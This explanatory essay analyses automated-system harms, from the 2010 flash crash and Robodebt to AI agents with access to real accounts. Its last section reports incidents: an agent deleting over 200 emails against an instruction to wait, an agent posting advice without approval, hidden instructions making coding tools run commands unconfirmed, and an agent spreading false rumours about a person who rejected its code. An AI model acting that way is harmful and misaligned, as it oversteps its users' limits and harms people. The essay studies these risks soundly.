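| 2:45:28 | E-Minis reach their low; the program has sold about 35,000; the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and E-Mini prices soon start to rise |
| 2:45:52 | The New York Stock Exchange slows trading in Procter & Gamble |
| 2:47:15 | Procter & Gamble, at about $60 before the crash, trades at $39.37 |
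| 2:47:54 | Accenture, at about $30 before the crash, trades at one cent |
| 2:51 | The program finishes |
| 3:08 | E-Minis are nearly back to their earlier price, and most shares have recovered |

Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and try never to hold a large position. Others were arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets. The arbitrageurs bought the cheaper E-Minis and sold shares or index funds, which spread the fall to the stock market.

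The fast traders soon wanted to get rid of what they had bought, and they sold much of it to one another. According to the staff report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds before 2:45:27 but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The market looked busy, but hardly anyone was willing to keep the contracts.

Other buyers were leaving because many firms had safety checks that stopped their own trading when prices moved strangely. Each check protected the firm that used it, but together the checks removed buyers just when they were needed. By 2:45:28 there were offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. Duffy (2010), chairman of the exchange operator CME, told a Senate committee that just before then, the sale of 1,100 contracts had pushed the price down 12.75 points in about half a second. That means about $58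 million of selling cut the price of the whole index by 1.2%.

At that moment an automatic safeguard paused E-Mini trading for five seconds because waiting sell orders would have moved the price more than six points at once. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then held an auction to match the accumulated orders, as it does at the start of each day. The safeguard was itself a weak automated system that worked without understanding why prices were falling.

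Shares kept falling for a few more minutes. The New York exchange slowed automatic trading in stocks that were moving too fast, but other exchanges did not, so orders went to places with even fewer buyers. Many small investors had left stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell once a price falls to a certain level. When those orders arrived, sometimes the only bids left were stub quotes, placeholders as low as a penny that dealers posted because the rules required them always to quote a price. Nobody expected to trade at those prices, but the exchanges' computers filled orders at them as they would at any other price. Some Apple shares sold for nearly $100,000 each because dealers had posted similar placeholder offers to sell.

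### How the selling sped itself up

Selling at nine per cent of trading volume is usually cautious, because heavy trading usually means many people are willing to buy. But the program counted every trade, including those in which fast traders resold contracts they had just bought from it. Its own sales could therefore raise the volume and cause it to sell faster.

A toy model can show how this works. Let B be the background volume per minute, S the program's sales this minute, and m the number of further trades that each contract sold sets off. Then:

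sales next minute = 0.09 × (B + (1 + m) × S)

Sales settle at 0.09B ÷ (1 − 0.09(1 + m)) contracts a minute, the level at which they stay the same from one minute to the next. The table assumes that the background volume, B, is 10,000 contracts a minute and that the program starts from zero.

| Further trades per contract sold (m) | Sales per minute settle near | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|
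| 0 | 990 | 76 minutes |
| 5 | 1,960 | 40 minutes |
| 9 | 9,000 | 16 minutes |
| 12 | No limit | 10 minutes |

Raising m from 0 to 5 only doubles the pace of selling, but raising m from 5 to 9 more than quadruples the pace. Once m exceeds about 10, each contract the program sells leads it to sell more than one in the next minute, and sales grow until the order runs out. A program tested on calm days, when m is low, would look safe.

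The model is only illustrative, since it leaves out prices, treats m as constant and uses a made-up background volume. Real volume did rise sharply. CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) reports that 73,880 E-Minis traded in the five minutes from 2:30 and 276,094 in the five minutes from 2:45. The program's 9% target would have risen from about 1,300 contracts a minute to about 5,000. Some of the extra volume came from people reacting to the news or to falling prices, so the program's own sales can't account for all of it.

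CME already rejected any E-Mini order for more than 2,000 contracts and any sell order priced more than 12 points below the last trade. These limits on individual orders were meant to catch typing errors. They couldn't stop a program that sold 75,000 contracts in small pieces at the current price.

### The dispute over causes

CME rejected the view that the big sale had caused the crash. In a response reproduced by the blog Misunderstood Finance, it pointed out that 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume. In the three and a half minutes before the low, when prices fell fastest, the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales. It sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising.

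Total volume is a poor measure of how much selling a market can absorb, because one contract passed back and forth ten times adds ten to the volume without finding a lasting buyer. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used confidential records of every E-Mini trade to measure how much the market's middlemen were willing to hold. They identified the middlemen by how each account had traded over the previous three days, so the crash itself did not affect who counted as one. The middlemen's combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, so the order was at least 12 times as large as the most they held.

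CME's stronger objection is that the program sold about 35,000 contracts as prices fell and 40,000 as they recovered. If its selling had been enough to cause a crash by itself, prices should have kept falling after the pause. Selling that fast seems to have been dangerous mainly when buyers were scarce.

CME had an interest in this argument because the crash began on its exchange. It suggested instead that the stock exchanges' conflicting rules might have caused it. Those rules help explain why Accenture's shares traded at a penny, but not why E-Minis had already fallen so far.

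In the same study, Kirilenko and colleagues also examined whether high-frequency traders had behaved unusually, by comparing changes in traders' holdings with changes in price, second by second. For the fastest traders, the relationship on 6 May was the same as on the three days before. They tended to buy just before prices rose, often by taking up offers that slower traders had not yet updated. For the slower market makers, the relationship changed during the crash. So the fastest traders probably did not set off the crash by suddenly changing their behaviour. No rule required anyone to keep buying E-Minis, though, and the fastest traders could still have made the crash worse by holding very little and trading very fast, as they always did.

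The study and the staff report mostly agree, but they aren't independent, because the staff report's account of E-Mini trading relied partly on an early version of the study.

In April 2015, five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded futures from the United Kingdom. Sarao had practised spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. His large sell orders could make prices seem likely to fall, which might prompt other traders and other firms' programs to sell first. In its 2015 complaint, the CFTC alleged that Sarao's program had run continuously for more than two hours before the plunge. According to a court order described by Hedgeweek, the program changed its orders more than 81,000 times on the day of the crash but traded only 81 contracts. At their height, the fake orders made up 20% to 29% of all the offers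 to sell.

Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). The court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. A judge later sentenced him to a year of home detention, after he helped the government catch other market cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

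Sarao was probably not the main cause. He cancelled the program's orders at 2:40, about two minutes before the steepest part of the fall. He also admitted creating artificial prices on several other days, none of which had a comparable crash. The academics Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin examined detailed trading data and thought it "highly unlikely" that his orders could have caused the crash, according to FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*. Like the regulators, they blamed the large sale, the way the company carried it out and the state of the market that day. Sarao's orders probably made a fragile market somewhat more fragile. His program is a rare early example of a simple system that did harm while serving a bad goal, in this case its owner's.

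CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". That seems right, but some causes mattered more than others. The best evidence for blaming the selling program is the company's earlier sale, which was as large but much slower and caused no crash. Market conditions also differed between the two days, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selling faster.

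### Does Perrow's theory fit?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some disasters come from the way a system is organized, even when each fault is small. He looked at two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. The parts of an interactively complex system can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, a problem spreads so fast that people have little time or slack to recover. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, part of the reactor core melted after a pump shut down, a valve stuck and an indicator misled the operators.

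In the magazine Nautilus, the risk consultant Chris Clearfield and the philosopher James Owen Weatherall applied this theory to the flash crash. The crash fits the first property well, since the fund company's staff had no reason to expect that a sale of index futures would lead somebody to sell Accenture shares for a penny each. Even the safeguards interacted badly, because slowing trading on one exchange sent orders to weaker ones.

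The flash crash only partly fits the description of a tightly coupled system. The fall spread between markets within minutes, too fast for anybody to work out what was happening. But futures prices began to recover after trading paused for five seconds. An exchange can stop trading with one command, whereas a reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after operators shut the reactor down. Regulators therefore have some control over how tightly a market is coupled.

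Clearfield and Weatherall went further and compared the market to a sandpile, which grows until any falling grain can start an avalanche. They thought it was a mistake to ask whether Waddell & Reed or Sarao had caused the crash, because almost anything could have set it off. The comparison explains why similar sales on other days did no harm, but it is hard to test because nobody had measured beforehand how close the market was to a crash. It also gives too little weight to the rules that traders choose. A program that stopped selling when buyers disappeared would have been less likely to set off a crash, however unstable the market was.

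### A trillion dollars that mostly came back

The sell-off briefly wiped about $1 trillion off share values, according to the Los Angeles Times. Shares regained most of that value within the hour, and an investor who did nothing all afternoon lost almost nothing because of the crash. The $1 trillion therefore can't be compared with the money that Robodebt collected or with Knight's loss.

Some people lost money permanently, because the exchanges cancelled only trades at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. More than 20,000 trades between 2:40 and 3:00 were that far off, including sales of Accenture shares for a penny. But suppose someone had left an order to sell 100 Procter & Gamble shares if the price fell to $54, and the shares sold for $39.37. That sale would have stood, because the price was only about 34% below $60. Buying the shares back at $60 would have cost $2,063 more than the sale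 brought in.

On the first test, the interface did let the software have a wide effect, because CME's computers accepted each order without anybody's approval and links between markets spread the effect to shares. But the interface explains less here than it did at Knight, since a broker could also have sold 75,000 contracts by hand, though probably not in 20 minutes. The selling program could do little more than multiply trading volume by 0.09, and it could help cause a crash only when buyers were scarce and other programs passed its contracts around. Because those conditions held that afternoon, the harm threshold was very low, much lower than on an ordinary afternoon.

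The third test is whether a more capable system would have done less harm, and the answer differs between the seller and the fast traders. A slightly better selling program would have helped. E-Minis fell about 5% after the sale began, so a program set to stop if the price dropped 2% would have halted well before the low. The company had already used programs that took account of price in its earlier sale.

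More capable programs might not have made the fast traders less harmful. The programs they had were already good at their task, which was to make money without holding large positions. A more capable program might have predicted the plunge and stopped buying sooner, which would have been sensible for its owner but worse for everyone else. To keep such traders in a falling market, an exchange would have to pay them or require them to stay.

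### Trading halts since 2010

Regulators responded mainly with rules that stop or limit trading. The SEC banned stub quotes later in 2010. Since 2013, US exchanges have kept each stock within a price band around its recent average, usually 5% either way for large companies. If a price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, all exchanges pause trading in that stock for five minutes. Under this rule, Accenture could not have dropped straight from $30 to a penny, because nobody could have sold it below about $28.50 until the band moved.

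Another rule halts trading across the whole stock market. In 2010 it took effect only if the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell 10%, and the Dow fell about 9% that day. The rule now uses the S&P 500. A 7% fall stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. A repeat of the 2010 plunge would probably trigger the first halt.

These rules have a mixed record. On 24 August 2015, shares fell sharply at the opening, and exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 stocks and funds. Some index funds fell much further than the shares they held, partly because traders couldn't value a fund while some of its shares were paused. Perrow's theory predicts this kind of trouble from added safeguards. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, the market-wide rule halted trading on four days, and trading resumed each time without a flash crash.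 A halt can bring back missing buyers, but shares kept falling on most of those days because the bad news remained.

A badly set limit can also cause the rush it is meant to prevent. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Investors hurried to sell before a halt could stop them, and the market closed early on two of the first four days. The authorities then dropped the rule.

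### AI agents that make the same trade

Central banks now worry that AI agents will react to one another, as simpler programs did in 2010. A 2025 Bank of England report said that AI could lead firms to behave alike, according to GlobalCapital's *Bank of England highlights risks of AI, but keeps being 'reactive'*. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, said the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", and asked for more work on AI agents in payments and markets (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the Bank rejected an accusation from Members of Parliament that it was waiting to see what happened, and said it was testing whether AI agents would all buy or sell together.

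Herding could matter even if each sale is small. Suppose 100 funds each hold $10 billion of shares and use agents built on the same AI model. A worrying headline appears, and every agent sells $100 million of E-Minis. At 2010 prices, each sale would be about 1,800 contracts, which is within CME's limit for a single order. Together the sales would come to $10 billion, nearly two and a half times the order that preceded the flash crash. Each agent's decision might have been correct if the others had not sold too.

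More capable agents might avoid this by anticipating one another, or they might just race to sell first. They could also learn to cooperate against other traders. Jonathan Hall, a Bank of England committee member, warned in November 2026 that AI trading agents might collude (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

So far, few firms have given agents that much freedom. The Bank and another UK regulator surveyed financial firms and published the results in October 2026. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that 80% used agents to support decisions that people still controlled. Agents could act within set restrictions at 46% of firms and had broad autonomy at only 2%. The committee thought firms still made limited use of agents in the most important financial functions. It also warned that agents could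 speed up withdrawals and sales even if each one worked as intended.

That warning matters for choosing a safeguard. Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, discussed the risks from AI agents in *Agents of change*, at a European Central Bank forum in June. According to a news report carried by Euronext, Breeden said the Bank was considering market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches for use if faulty AI models threatened the market. A switch that depends on finding a faulty model would not have helped in 2010, because the selling program was not faulty. The five-second pause was triggered only by an imminent price move, so it would have worked equally well whether the cause was a bug, a spoofer or many agents each acting sensibly.

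Such a pause requires an exchange that can impose it. At the same forum, the economist Adrian (2026) pointed out that AI may bring fast automated trading to private and fragmented markets, where circuit breakers and kill switches may be less effective. If buyers and sellers deal directly, there may be no single place to stop them. The Bank of England is also working on Project Logos with the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. In the project, AI agents manage portfolios in simulated markets. Before firms let agents trade with real money, simulations like these could measure how often the agents make the same trade.

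## Whether automation or the institution caused the harm

Unlike the flash crash, which nobody chose, the Robodebt and Dutch childcare debts came from rules that people chose. Critics who blame the institutions argue that ministers and officials adopted harsh or unlawful policies and that the software only carried them out. If those institutions would have done similar harm by hand, their software did not lower the threshold for causing large-scale harm.

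### People chose the policies

The AI researcher Anton van den Hengel wrote in an email quoted in the University of Adelaide's *A failure of artificial intelligence* (2021), "The problem with Robodebt was the policy, not the technology." He thought the software did its job very effectively, but that the job was daft. In a statement carried by Medianet (2023), he said that automation magnifies the impact of human decisions, "but they remain human decisions".

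The sociologist Paul Henman, who also has a degree in computer science, subtitled a 2025 article "why Robodebt was not a techno-failure", according to his University of Queensland staff profile, *Professor Paul Henman*. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, by the legal scholar Terry Carney (2026), groups the article with work that blames a public service too eager to please ministers, and uses the phrase "useful idiots" for the officials.

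Carney also describes Jacob Priergaard's more specific explanation. Australian departments have to find savings to pay for new proposals, but the department that delivered welfare could not change who was entitled to it, because another department controlled that policy. It could save money only by making its service cheaper or by recovering more from recipients. Hannah and Botterill, in *Ignoring harm, saving face*, add that senior officials helped sustain the scheme by avoiding knowledge of its faults. Both the budget pressure and the officials' avoidance could exist in an office without computers.

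The Dutch scandal is the best evidence for the view that the institution, rather than automation, caused the harm. Officials ran their group investigations without the risk model, and these were even more skewed against families of foreign descent than the investigations that used it. The strict recovery rule also did not depend on software.

Josh Kroll, in Brookings' *Why AI is just automation*, calls "The computer decided" a fallacy, because people choose what to automate and which rules to use. One of his examples is the formula that Stanford's hospitals used to decide which staff would get the first Covid-19 vaccines. It gave much more weight to the risk of dying from an infection than to the risk of catching one, so only five of 1,300 resident doctors made the first group. When people pointed this out, reviewers who could override the formula added only two more residents and kept hundreds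 of senior staff who were working from home.

### What automation added

Automation can also affect which policies an institution adopts, by making them affordable. At the old pace of 20,000 files a year, Centrelink's officers would have needed 43 years to work through the 866,857 discrepancies the department planned to pursue. Finishing in three years would have required about 14 times as many officers. Moynihan, in *Robodebt*, puts the savings goal at a combined A$4.77 billion from debt recovery and lower public service costs. A minister might have turned down the same plan if it had meant paying for thousands of extra staff. Instead, according to CEDA's *Australia has a strong hand. Are we playing it well?*, the government assumed that carrying out the scheme would cost nothing.

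Automation also took decisions away from staff who might have balked. Henman's earlier paper, *The computer says 'DEBT'*, reports that managers told Centrelink officers not to stop a debt even when the officers suspected it was wrong. That instruction suggests that some officers probably wanted to stop debts. Officers had to send people back to the website to contest their debts, even when the website didn't work for them, and couldn't add evidence of income that the agency already held. Some officers described their clients' distress to journalists anonymously, and the agency warned staff that leaking could be a crime.

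Staff might still have agreed to run the scheme by hand. Dutch officials carried out their group investigations for years, and Post Office investigators kept pursuing subpostmasters. Staff are more likely to act as a check if they can see the whole case and their managers let them change the result.

Australian agencies unlawfully cancelled job seekers' payments using software that did not follow current policy. Carney recounts that the law changed in April 2022 to make cancellation optional instead of mandatory. The employment department took ten months to pause the cancellations after recognising that its software still followed the old law. Parliament had chosen the milder policy, so the harm came from out-of-date software and from managers who were slow to switch it off.

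Strategic Analysis Australia's *Robo debt and digital government* reports that the Royal Commission called the automation of decisions in Robodebt "a massive systemic failure". The evidence best fits a middle view from the media scholar Terry Flew, included in a statement from the Australian Academy of the Humanities, that political interests were at work but automation gave them a new instrument of enforcement.

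### Two causes that multiply

There is no single way to divide the harm between the policy and the software when one multiplies the effect of the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency's staff can handle 20,000 cases a year, its software can handle 400,000, and each case leads to one bill. If the agency insists on proof of income, 2% of its bills are wrong, compared with 50% if it accepts averages.

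| Wrong bills a year | Staff handle the cases | Software handles the cases |
|---|---|---|
| The agency insists on proof | 400 | 8,000 |
| The agency accepts averages | 10,000 | 200,000 |

With both the bad policy and the software, there are 200,000 wrong bills. Dropping the policy alone would prevent 192,000 of them (96%), and dropping the software alone would prevent 190,000 (95%). People who blame the policy and people who blame the software can therefore both say correctly that removing the cause they blame would prevent nearly all the harm.

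Van den Hengel's concession about magnified impact matters because whether automation made the difference depends partly on how large a harm one is asking about. In the table, the bad policy harms at least 5,000 people even without software, but it harms at least 100,000 only with software.

This arithmetic fits Robodebt fairly well, but it fits the Dutch scandal less well because officials there could do much of the damage by hand. It doesn't fit Knight Capital at all, because Knight had no policy of buying billions of dollars of unwanted shares.

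### Evidence that could separate the two views

An agency could settle much of the argument by randomly assigning similar cases to staff and to software under the same written rule. Researchers would then compare how often each made wrong decisions. The two error rates should be close if the institution is the main cause, but the staff's rate should be much lower if staff catch errors that the software misses. The experiment would not show whether the software's lower cost leads the agency to open more cases, so researchers would also need the agency's cost estimates and evidence of what it would have done if it had to pay more for staff.

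Governments have seldom run experiments to separate the effects of automation from those of the institution, but some comparisons come close. Michigan's fraud findings were wrong about half as often when staff were involved, although those cases may have differed from the fully automated ones. Auditors could also compare a random sample of debts from Robodebt's manual phase in 2015 with a sample from the automated years.

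Indiana provides a better comparison. From 2007 it moved welfare applications in about two-thirds of its counties from local caseworkers to a remote, partly automated system run by IBM. The other counties kept the old system, and the eligibility rules were the same in both groups. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (2023), by the economists Derek Wu and Bruce Meyer, compares the two groups using linked records on nearly 3 million recipients. A year after the change, enrolment in the affected counties had fallen by 15% for food assistance, 24% for cash assistance and 4% for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes.

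The way Indiana delivered benefits affected who received them, even though the eligibility rules were the same. But the change combined software with outsourcing, call centres and the loss of a personal caseworker, so the study can't isolate the effect of the software. And some people who lost benefits may not have been entitled to them.

### What formal rules protect

Another objection to blaming formalization is that it also prevents harm. Officials with discretion can be lazy, prejudiced or corrupt. Kroll points out that when bankers could make exceptions to lending rules, the exceptions often went to well-connected customers. Andrews (2022), in *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that a rule-based system gives the same answer for the same inputs. Andrews also thinks much of human history contradicts the idea that putting people in charge leads to ethical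 results.

Digital records make it easier to find out what went wrong. An official's reasons may be impossible to recover years later, but a program can store the data, the rule and the result for every decision. Such records helped regulators trace the cause of Knight's failure and allowed Michigan's staff to review old fraud findings. But they help only if somebody reads them. Andrews also complains that many government systems do not record the legal rule behind a result.

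Records also make some harm reversible, especially financial losses. The Australian government could work out whom to refund after Robodebt, and exchanges could cancel the most extreme trades after the flash crash. But a refund can't restore a lost home or undo a child's time in care.

Fixed procedures can give everybody the same right of appeal, but people still have to use it. According to Carney, only about one in 2,000 robodebts reached an independent review of its merits, so those reviews could have corrected at most that share of the debts. By contrast, hard limits take effect without a complaint from the victim, as the five-second pause in E-Mini trading did and a limit on Knight's orders would have.

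### When an algorithm beats a judge

The best-known evidence that an algorithm can improve on official discretion concerns bail, the decision whether to release a defendant before trial. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied about 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court. The researchers trained a model to predict that risk from the defendant's current charge, record and age, but not race.

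Testing the model was difficult because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. The researchers used the fact that courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and that some judges released more people than others. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose later behaviour was known, and had the model choose which of them to jail as well, until the total jailing rate matched that of a stricter judge. They could then compare how many of the remaining defendants missed court with how many of those released by the stricter judge did.

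In a simulation of a citywide policy, the model could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed dates. The judges jailed about 26 of every 100 defendants, while the model would have jailed about 15 under the second option. The model could achieve either result while also reducing racial disparities in jailing.

These are large gains, but they came from a simulation in which judges followed the model. Starting in 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score in actual cases. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that releases rose only slightly and that judges gradually returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose somewhat. Kentucky's score was also much simpler than the New York model, so the two studies don't contradict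 each other.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by the economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, reports that about 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but the other 10% did better. This suggests a more selective approach than taking away every judge's power to override, even if judges often ignore a good algorithm. An agency that tracks its overrides could learn which officials are good at spotting the algorithm's mistakes, and what those officials notice.

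Bail decisions also differ from debt recovery because they depend on what a defendant will do, which nobody can look up, so better predictions are valuable. Robodebt debts depended on what a person had earned in a past fortnight, which a payslip could settle. Evidence that models predict well therefore doesn't justify using an estimate in place of a payslip.

### Systems that never caused a scandal

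All the main cases of harm became known because something went badly wrong, so they can show how automated systems fail but not how often. Seven disasters could come from 70 automated systems, a failure rate of 10%, or from 70,000, a rate of 0.01%.

Most rule-based decisions attract little attention. Dutch software settled about 90% of 11 million tax returns a year without a comparable scandal, but that doesn't mean the decisions were right. If it got one in 200 of those returns wrong, it made about 50,000 mistakes a year, and many of the people affected may never have noticed.

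Offices where people make the decisions also cause disasters. In Britain's Windrush scandal, officials applying strict rules about documents wrongly detained, deported or denied services to Commonwealth migrants who had lived in the country legally for decades but lacked the papers to prove it. A list of only automated failures would make human officials look safer than they are.

A fair sample would begin with a list of all large public decision systems, manual and automated, regardless of how they had turned out. Researchers would randomly select similar numbers of manual and automated systems, then select perhaps 1,000 decisions from each system. Independent experts would decide those cases again without seeing the original results. The researchers would record how many decisions were wrong, how much harm each mistake caused, and how long the institution took to correct it.

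Parts of this already exist. In 2024, Weatherall, Henman and colleagues mapped the automated systems used by state and local governments in New South Wales, according to Henman's University of Queensland profile. A similar map could supply the automated half of the starting list. The US food assistance programme checks a random sample of its cases every year, but the check doesn't compare software with staff. In the 2024 fiscal year, reviewers found that about 11% of payments by value were too high or too low.

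*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by the psychologist William Grove and colleagues, reviews 136 studies in which experts and formulas had made the same predictions about health or behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, they clearly beat the experts in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts clearly beat the formulas in 6% to 16%. This is strong evidence that simple formulas often match or beat experts at prediction. It is weak evidence about large failures, because the studies didn't measure what happened when an agency acted on a bad formula for years.

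Even a random sample could miss those failures. If one automated system in 200 ended in disaster, a random sample of 100 systems would have a 61% chance of containing no disasters. Researchers would need about 600 systems to have a 95% chance of including at least one. The famous cases are therefore still useful evidence about rare, large harms, although they can't show whether automated systems cause more of these harms than human offices do.

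### The cases against the three tests

The table applies the three tests to each main case. Several answers are judgements, because nobody ran the comparison that would settle them.

| Case | Did the interface give the system its reach? | Similar harm without automation? | Less harm from a more capable system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Yes | Yes in kind, but to far fewer people | Little less, unless it could get employers' records |
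| Dutch childcare benefits | Partly; officials decided who had to repay | Mostly yes | Perhaps more harm, under the strict rule |
| Australian aged care | Yes; the law makes the result final | Unknown; nobody has measured the tool's error rate | Little less, without an override |
| Michigan unemployment | Yes | Some; staff also made many wrong findings | Yes, if it could check the facts before a finding |
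| Post Office Horizon | Partly; people chose to prosecute | Probably not; faulty software created the shortfalls | Yes, with fewer bugs or a quicker diagnosis |
| Knight Capital | Yes | No | Yes; it only had to count |
| 2010 flash crash | Partly; buyers also had to be scarce | Unlikely within 20 minutes | Yes for the seller, perhaps not for the fast traders |

Knight is the only case that clearly passes the first two tests for whether formalization lowered the harm threshold. Robodebt also passes if the harm in question is large enough. The Dutch scandal is the weakest example, although people often cite it as the leading case of harm by algorithm. The cases show that a system with hardly any capability can cause national-scale harm through an institution that acts on its bad outputs, but not that every institution with digital records and fixed rules is dangerous.

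### Which kinds of formalization are dangerous

The danger depends first on whether execution is automatic, so that a result takes effect before anybody has examined it. Knight's orders bound the firm within a fraction of a second, and Robodebt's software sent demands without an officer's decision. If an agency uses the same software to draft decisions for staff, they can catch errors, provided they have time to read the drafts.

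Errors last when no one can override a system's decisions. Australia's aged care tool has no override, but an assessor still has to speak to each person, so the number of assessors limits how fast mistakes can spread. Robodebt was more dangerous because it also sent its debt demands automatically, with no cap on the number of wrong ones.

A cap can also give staff time to check a sample before any harm is done. A welfare agency could hold its first 1,000 automated demands until staff had reread a random 100. If half the demands were wrong, staff would expect to find about 50 mistakes before any recipient got a bill. Robodebt's managers could have run such a check with very little effort.

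Caps on single decisions aren't enough, as the flash crash showed. Carney describes a similar problem in Australian welfare, where Centrelink's computers misapplied the law on earnings from work that overlapped two payment fortnights and produced at least 100,000 overpayments and underpayments. Each error could be small, but the errors built up over long periods. A useful limit would therefore have to apply to the total effect on each person and across the whole scheme.

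Formal rules could also restrict what software may do. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving AI agents revocable authority and machine-readable legal limits, which a separate system would check as the agents act. This would make the institution more formalized and possibly safer. But somebody would have to keep the limits up to date, or they could fail like the software that kept cancelling job seekers' payments after the law had changed.

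## AI agents with access to institutional systems

Each system in the cases so far served one institution. Robodebt's software could bill welfare recipients because DHS had connected it to the department's records and letters. Knight's router could trade shares but not cancel benefits. An AI agent built on a language model could do either job with the right login. The agent runs in a loop. The model receives a request and the contents of a screen or file, then produces an action, such as clicking a button or sending an email. Other software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, and the loop repeats until the task is finished.

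Suppose the warehouse worker who applied for help with rent gives an agent access to an email account, a bank account and the agency's website. The agent can find the March payslip, fill in the income box and pay the landlord. Neither the agency nor the bank has to install anything for this to work. If the agent enters the March figure with the back pay included, the agency's rule engine will refuse the claim as it did before, and the agency's records will show that the worker supplied the figure.

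### What wider access does to the harm model

A program used to run within a single agency, whose caseload limited how many decisions it could get wrong. A popular agent can act at every institution where its users have accounts. Suppose a million people each use the same agent to file one form a week, and it misreads one form in 1,000. If the resulting 1,000 wrong forms a week go to 500 agencies, each agency receives about two, which look like ordinary mistakes by two people. Robodebt's errors all came from one department, so journalists could see the pattern within months. Perhaps only the agent's developer could see the pattern in its errors, so they might continue for longer.

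The harm from an agent's error depends on which accounts the agent can access. An agent that misreads a name might draft an email to the wrong landlord, which the user can delete, but if it has access to a bank account, it might send that landlord $5,000. Jordi Weinstock, who teaches law at Harvard, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* that access to money makes an agent much more dangerous. Weinstock also worried about agents that keep running after finishing the job their owners gave them.

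Small error rates add up over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, has a 61% chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 95%. These figures are pessimistic for a good agent, which may notice and fix an early mistake, but noticing a mistaken payment does not reverse it.

### How agents connect to institutions

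Agents can use websites built for people, but firms increasingly build connections meant for agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format for connecting agents to tools and data. Linking ten agent products to 100 services could take up to 1,000 separate connections without a common format, but takes 110 implementations with one, because each product and service needs to support the format only once. The Agent2Agent Protocol sets a similar standard for messages between agents.

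These formats extend formalization to AI agents. They can confirm that an agent exists and has technical permission to act. But Blycha and colleagues point out that the formats can't establish who is legally responsible for the agent, or whether whoever authorized it had the right to do so. Knight's orders, by contrast, carried a broker's code that made one firm liable for every trade.

Blycha and colleagues also believe, though they have not measured it, that people in most organizations now use agents without approval, often without the directors' knowledge. If they are right, surveys of managers will understate how much agents can do. The Bank of England's survey of financial firms could have missed some of this use.

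### Ordinary mistakes with real accounts

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs research on alignment and safety at Meta (Fortune, 2026), connected an agent called OpenClaw to her main email inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a less important test inbox, but on the real one it deleted more than 200 emails, TechBriefly (2026) reported. In her post on X, reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, Yue wrote that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her computer. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* lists the event as an attempted deletion, but her post describes the agent deleting her inbox.

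A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, and the instruction to wait was lost. Weeks of testing didn't reveal the fault because the test inbox was too small to cause it. Her only safeguard was a sentence in the conversation. Knight had made a similar mistake with the $2 million limit on its 33 Account, which was written down but couldn't block an order.

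Another agent at Meta helped cause a security incident by giving bad advice. It posted an answer without approval, an employee acted on it, and staff could temporarily see sensitive data they weren't authorized to view. This account comes from *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, an essay arguing that even moderately capable AI could do great harm if people respond incompetently. The essay is a secondhand source and describes the incident in one sentence, so it is hard to judge how much the agent contributed. A colleague's wrong answer might have done the same damage, but if the agent had needed approval to post, someone would have had a chance to read the advice first.

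Approval steps can fail too. According to the same essay, Amazon's cloud business acknowledged that hidden instructions could make two of its programming tools run certain commands without asking the user to confirm them.

Weinstock describes an agent that submitted code to an open-source project and, after a person on the project rejected the code, spread false rumours about that person. The agent needed no special access to do this, since almost anyone can publish on the internet. This looks less like a mistake than the other incidents, because the agent targeted the person who had rejected its code.

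### ChatGPT and the cancelled humanities grants

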